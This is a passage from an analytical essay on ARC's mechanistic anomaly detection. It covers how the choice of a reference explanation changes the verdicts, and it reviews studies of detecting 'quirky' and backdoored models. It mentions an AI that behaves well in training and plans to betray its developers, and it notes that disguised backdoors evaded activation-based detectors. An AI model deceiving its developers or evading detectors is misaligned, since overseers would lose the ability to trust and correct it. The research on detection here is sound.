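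Even if it did, calling a reference "improved" requires some measure of how good an explanation is. ARC's surprise accounting might supply one. It would favour describing a mechanism once over listing 50 identical copies, because the list takes more bits and makes the outputs no less surprising. But researchers would then be choosing the reference for its quality, which the first premise was supposed to make unnecessary. Several references could also tie on that measure and still divide the behaviour differently.

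### Treating the choice as a convention

The choice of reference can change a score from 0 to 1, and with it whether the owner rejects a plan or carries it out. A defender of the argument could call the choice a harmless convention, like the choice between metres and feet, but a length in feet converts exactly into metres, and no such conversion exists between the two scores.

In some cases the choice is harmless. Christiano imagines asking an AI to put a strawberry on a plate. A robot picks one, crushes it on the way, and rebuilds it to look as good as new. Whether the result counts as a strawberry depends on how we define one, and Christiano is content to leave that to us. Similarly, a vault owner could decide that a diamond someone has broken and repaired is no longer the same diamond, but changing the definition would not recover a diamond that a thief has replaced.

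In the glider example, if a machine clears debris out of a glider's path, it seems to be a matter of taste whether the sensors fired "because of a glider". In another case, a glider hits some debris and starts to fall apart, and a second collision restores it. Christiano expects this to count as a glider only if such collisions are common enough in the training data, or if there is a systematic reason why many different kinds of collision leave gliders intact. So a reference explanation that lists each kind of collision separately may omit them because each is too rare, while one with a general argument that covers them all may include them.

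### Requiring every reference to agree

Researchers could instead accept an input only if it passes under every adequate reference. This would catch the fake, because at least one reference separates fakes from guards. It applies the every-explanation rule to references, and it amounts to the stricter version that Christiano mentioned to Kumar.

Flagging an input if any reference flags it would cause false alarms in the guards example. One reference with a mechanism for each guard is enough to flag every guard, however many other references would let them pass. If references with artificial splits also count as adequate, no input can pass. Flagging an input only if every reference flags it would instead miss fakes, because one reference that merges fakes with guards would let every fake through.

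Either policy therefore requires researchers to restrict the set of adequate references before comparing them, by excluding divisions that the argument doesn't use and mergers that an efficient test could separate. The remaining references can still describe the network differently, as long as they lead to the same verdict on the input in question. The definition of knowledge requires only the same agreement among the best explanations, so neither the reference nor the best explanation has to be unique.

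### More sensors and more varied data

Richer trusted data may make agreement easier to get. One problem in the glider example is the *glider gun*, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. Christiano's reference explanation includes the claim that gliders form by chance at the start, so it may not apply to gliders from a gun, and the method would flag them. If the scientists had glider guns in their data, they could insist on an explanation that covers those too. But they may be unable to collect any examples. Christiano imagines that guns arise only in worlds with advanced AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people labelling the data.

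More varied data would not stop us from dividing Reason 2. If half the trusted data came from new situations without guards, each guard's share would fall from 0.0077 to 0.00385, making it even easier to omit. Researchers could offset this by halving *ε*, but only if they were sure the new data contained no bad reasons.

A second sensor helps more. If one particular guard saved the diamond, a sub-explanation in ARC's two-sensor procedure can no longer omit him, because neither sensor's reading can be explained without him. A sub-explanation that includes him also explains the two readings together, as it would for any successful defence, so the input passes whether the reference explanation has one mechanism for the guards or 50.

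With this change, the result no longer depends on how the reference divides events *before* the diamond is safe. But the reference could still divide the link between the diamond's safety and the two sensors, for example into one link per week of footage. A sub-explanation could then omit the week in question. Researchers would still need to exclude artificial divisions, but only at that link, not throughout the explanation. Christiano was not sure the modified procedure would work, since it is not obvious what a correlation between two sensors means on a single input.

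### Obstacles at ARC

The former ARC researcher who proposed the case of the nanobot swarms reports that people at ARC disagreed about how often false alarms would occur. The researcher expected one whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill, while colleagues expected them only for more outlandish events. But the researcher doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one would look like. The disagreement may be hard to settle because, as in Reason 2, the answer depends on how the reference explanation is divided into mechanisms. A new type of drill would cause an alarm if the reference had a separate mechanism for each type, but not if it had one mechanism for all drills.

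The same problem affects attempts to catch an AI that behaves well in training and plans to betray its developers later. Christiano would treat the AI's decision about whether to be honest like the date check in the earlier example, using a sub-explanation that replaces the decision with the constant answer "be honest". The former ARC researcher describes the AI more broadly, as always doing whatever is most useful for gaining power. On that description, the AI betrays its developers for the same reason it used to help them. Christiano's substitution works only if the reference explanation treats the decision to be honest as a separate step.

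ARC has also studied an easier version of the problem, called *safe distillation*, in which researchers have a slow model they trust and a fast model they do not. An anomaly is any case where the two models would give different answers, so the definition does not refer to reasons. The detector must find these cases in about the time the fast model takes to run.

Here an anomaly is defined without a reference explanation, so the correct verdict does not depend on any choice of explanation. But detecting an anomaly still requires a good explanation, because the detector has to find the relevant parts of the fast model. The former ARC researcher is pessimistic about this. Suppose the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but the researcher cannot imagine matching the fast program's activations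 with parts of the exhaustive search.

Another idea at ARC was to look for tampering by its fragility. If we delete half of an honest plan, a robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other. If we delete half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. The researcher lists several problems:

- Checking every subset of a plan takes exponential time.
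- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, and half of that plan might not produce conflicting images.
- A robber might tamper with the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's defences would then produce conflicting images, although the AI was doing its job.

Deleting parts of the *explanation* for why the plan works, instead of parts of the plan, might address the problem of hired tamperers. But the researcher does not know what deleting a part such as "gravity is constant" would do. This version would also depend on how the explanation is divided into parts.

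### Experiments on quirky language models

Existing detectors summarise a network's internal states on trusted data and flag inputs whose states look different. They do not use explanations of the kind ARC wants, but they offer some evidence about whether trusted data alone determine what is normal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb if it mentioned one like "Bob". The questions covered ten topics, including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Anomaly detectors then had to detect when a model was answering in Bob's way, with trusted examples of Alice's way only.

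In an earlier version, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind both sets of experiments, reported that detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous example above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a detector could score well just by noticing the name, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. The trusted data had four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data had twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions.

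The experimenters tried many detectors. Some measured how far the network's activations were from their usual range. Others used *attribution*, which estimates how much removing the contribution of each part of the network would change the answer. The best detector trained only on trusted data scored an average of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples reached 0.94 and 0.79.

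| Topic | Mistral, average detector | Llama, average detector |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works on all models and tasks. On a few topics, detectors failed because Llama never learned to answer differently for the two characters. But it did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than chance on average.

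Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The scores of two pairs of these detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, while the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments on Mistral, activation detectors were nearly perfect on most topics but did poorly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where attribution detectors did better.

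So two detectors can start from the same network and the same trusted data and still find different anomalies. This supports the claim that trusted data do not determine a single standard of normality. But it is weak evidence that explanations disagree, because a detector may fail due to crude statistics even if the network has only one good explanation. The correlations also compare the detectors' overall scores on each task and layer, not how they classify individual inputs, so two detectors with the same score could make different mistakes.

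Agreement between detectors is also weak evidence. In the original version of the task, several detectors could have agreed perfectly because they all responded to the name "Bob". To test whether explanations disagree, researchers would need to take two adequate explanations of the same network's trusted behaviour and compare their results on each input.

### Using trusted examples as the reference

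A more recent method uses no explanation. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a set of trusted examples as the reference and ask whether any of them can account for the network's output on a new input. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how its loss changes on each trusted example and on the new input. Since they don't know the right answer for the new input, they measure its loss against the network's original answer. If the losses on a trusted example and the new input rise and fall together, the network probably uses the same mechanism for both.

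They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network, such as a small checkerboard that makes it classify any picture as an aeroplane. Across seven attacks and four sets of images, their method's average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. When attackers disguised a backdoor's effect on a language model's activations, detectors based on activations failed, but this method still worked.

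This avoids having to divide an explanation into reasons, but researchers must still decide how to combine the results for different trusted examples. By default, Keenan and colleagues average the correlations over all of them. For images, they found it better to average within each class, such as aeroplanes or cats, and take the highest average. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose an input has a correlation of 0.8 with 2% of the trusted examples and none with the rest. The overall average is 0.016, which looks anomalous. If those 2% form a class of their own, the highest class average is 0.8, which looks normal.

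Vault footage doesn't come divided into classes. If each guard appears in 2% of it, his shifts may look normal or anomalous depending on whether we group the footage by guard. Using finer groups makes an input more likely to pass as normal, whereas dividing the reasons more finely makes it less likely to pass ARC's test.

The method might also fail on a predictor like the SmartVault's. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a hidden mechanism must use weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, because other changes would harm the network's ordinary performance. That is plausible for a backdoor that an attacker has added. But a predictor that simulates physics might use the same weights to forecast how light reflects off a diamond and off a fake. The losses could then rise and fall together, and the trusted examples would appear to account for the theft.
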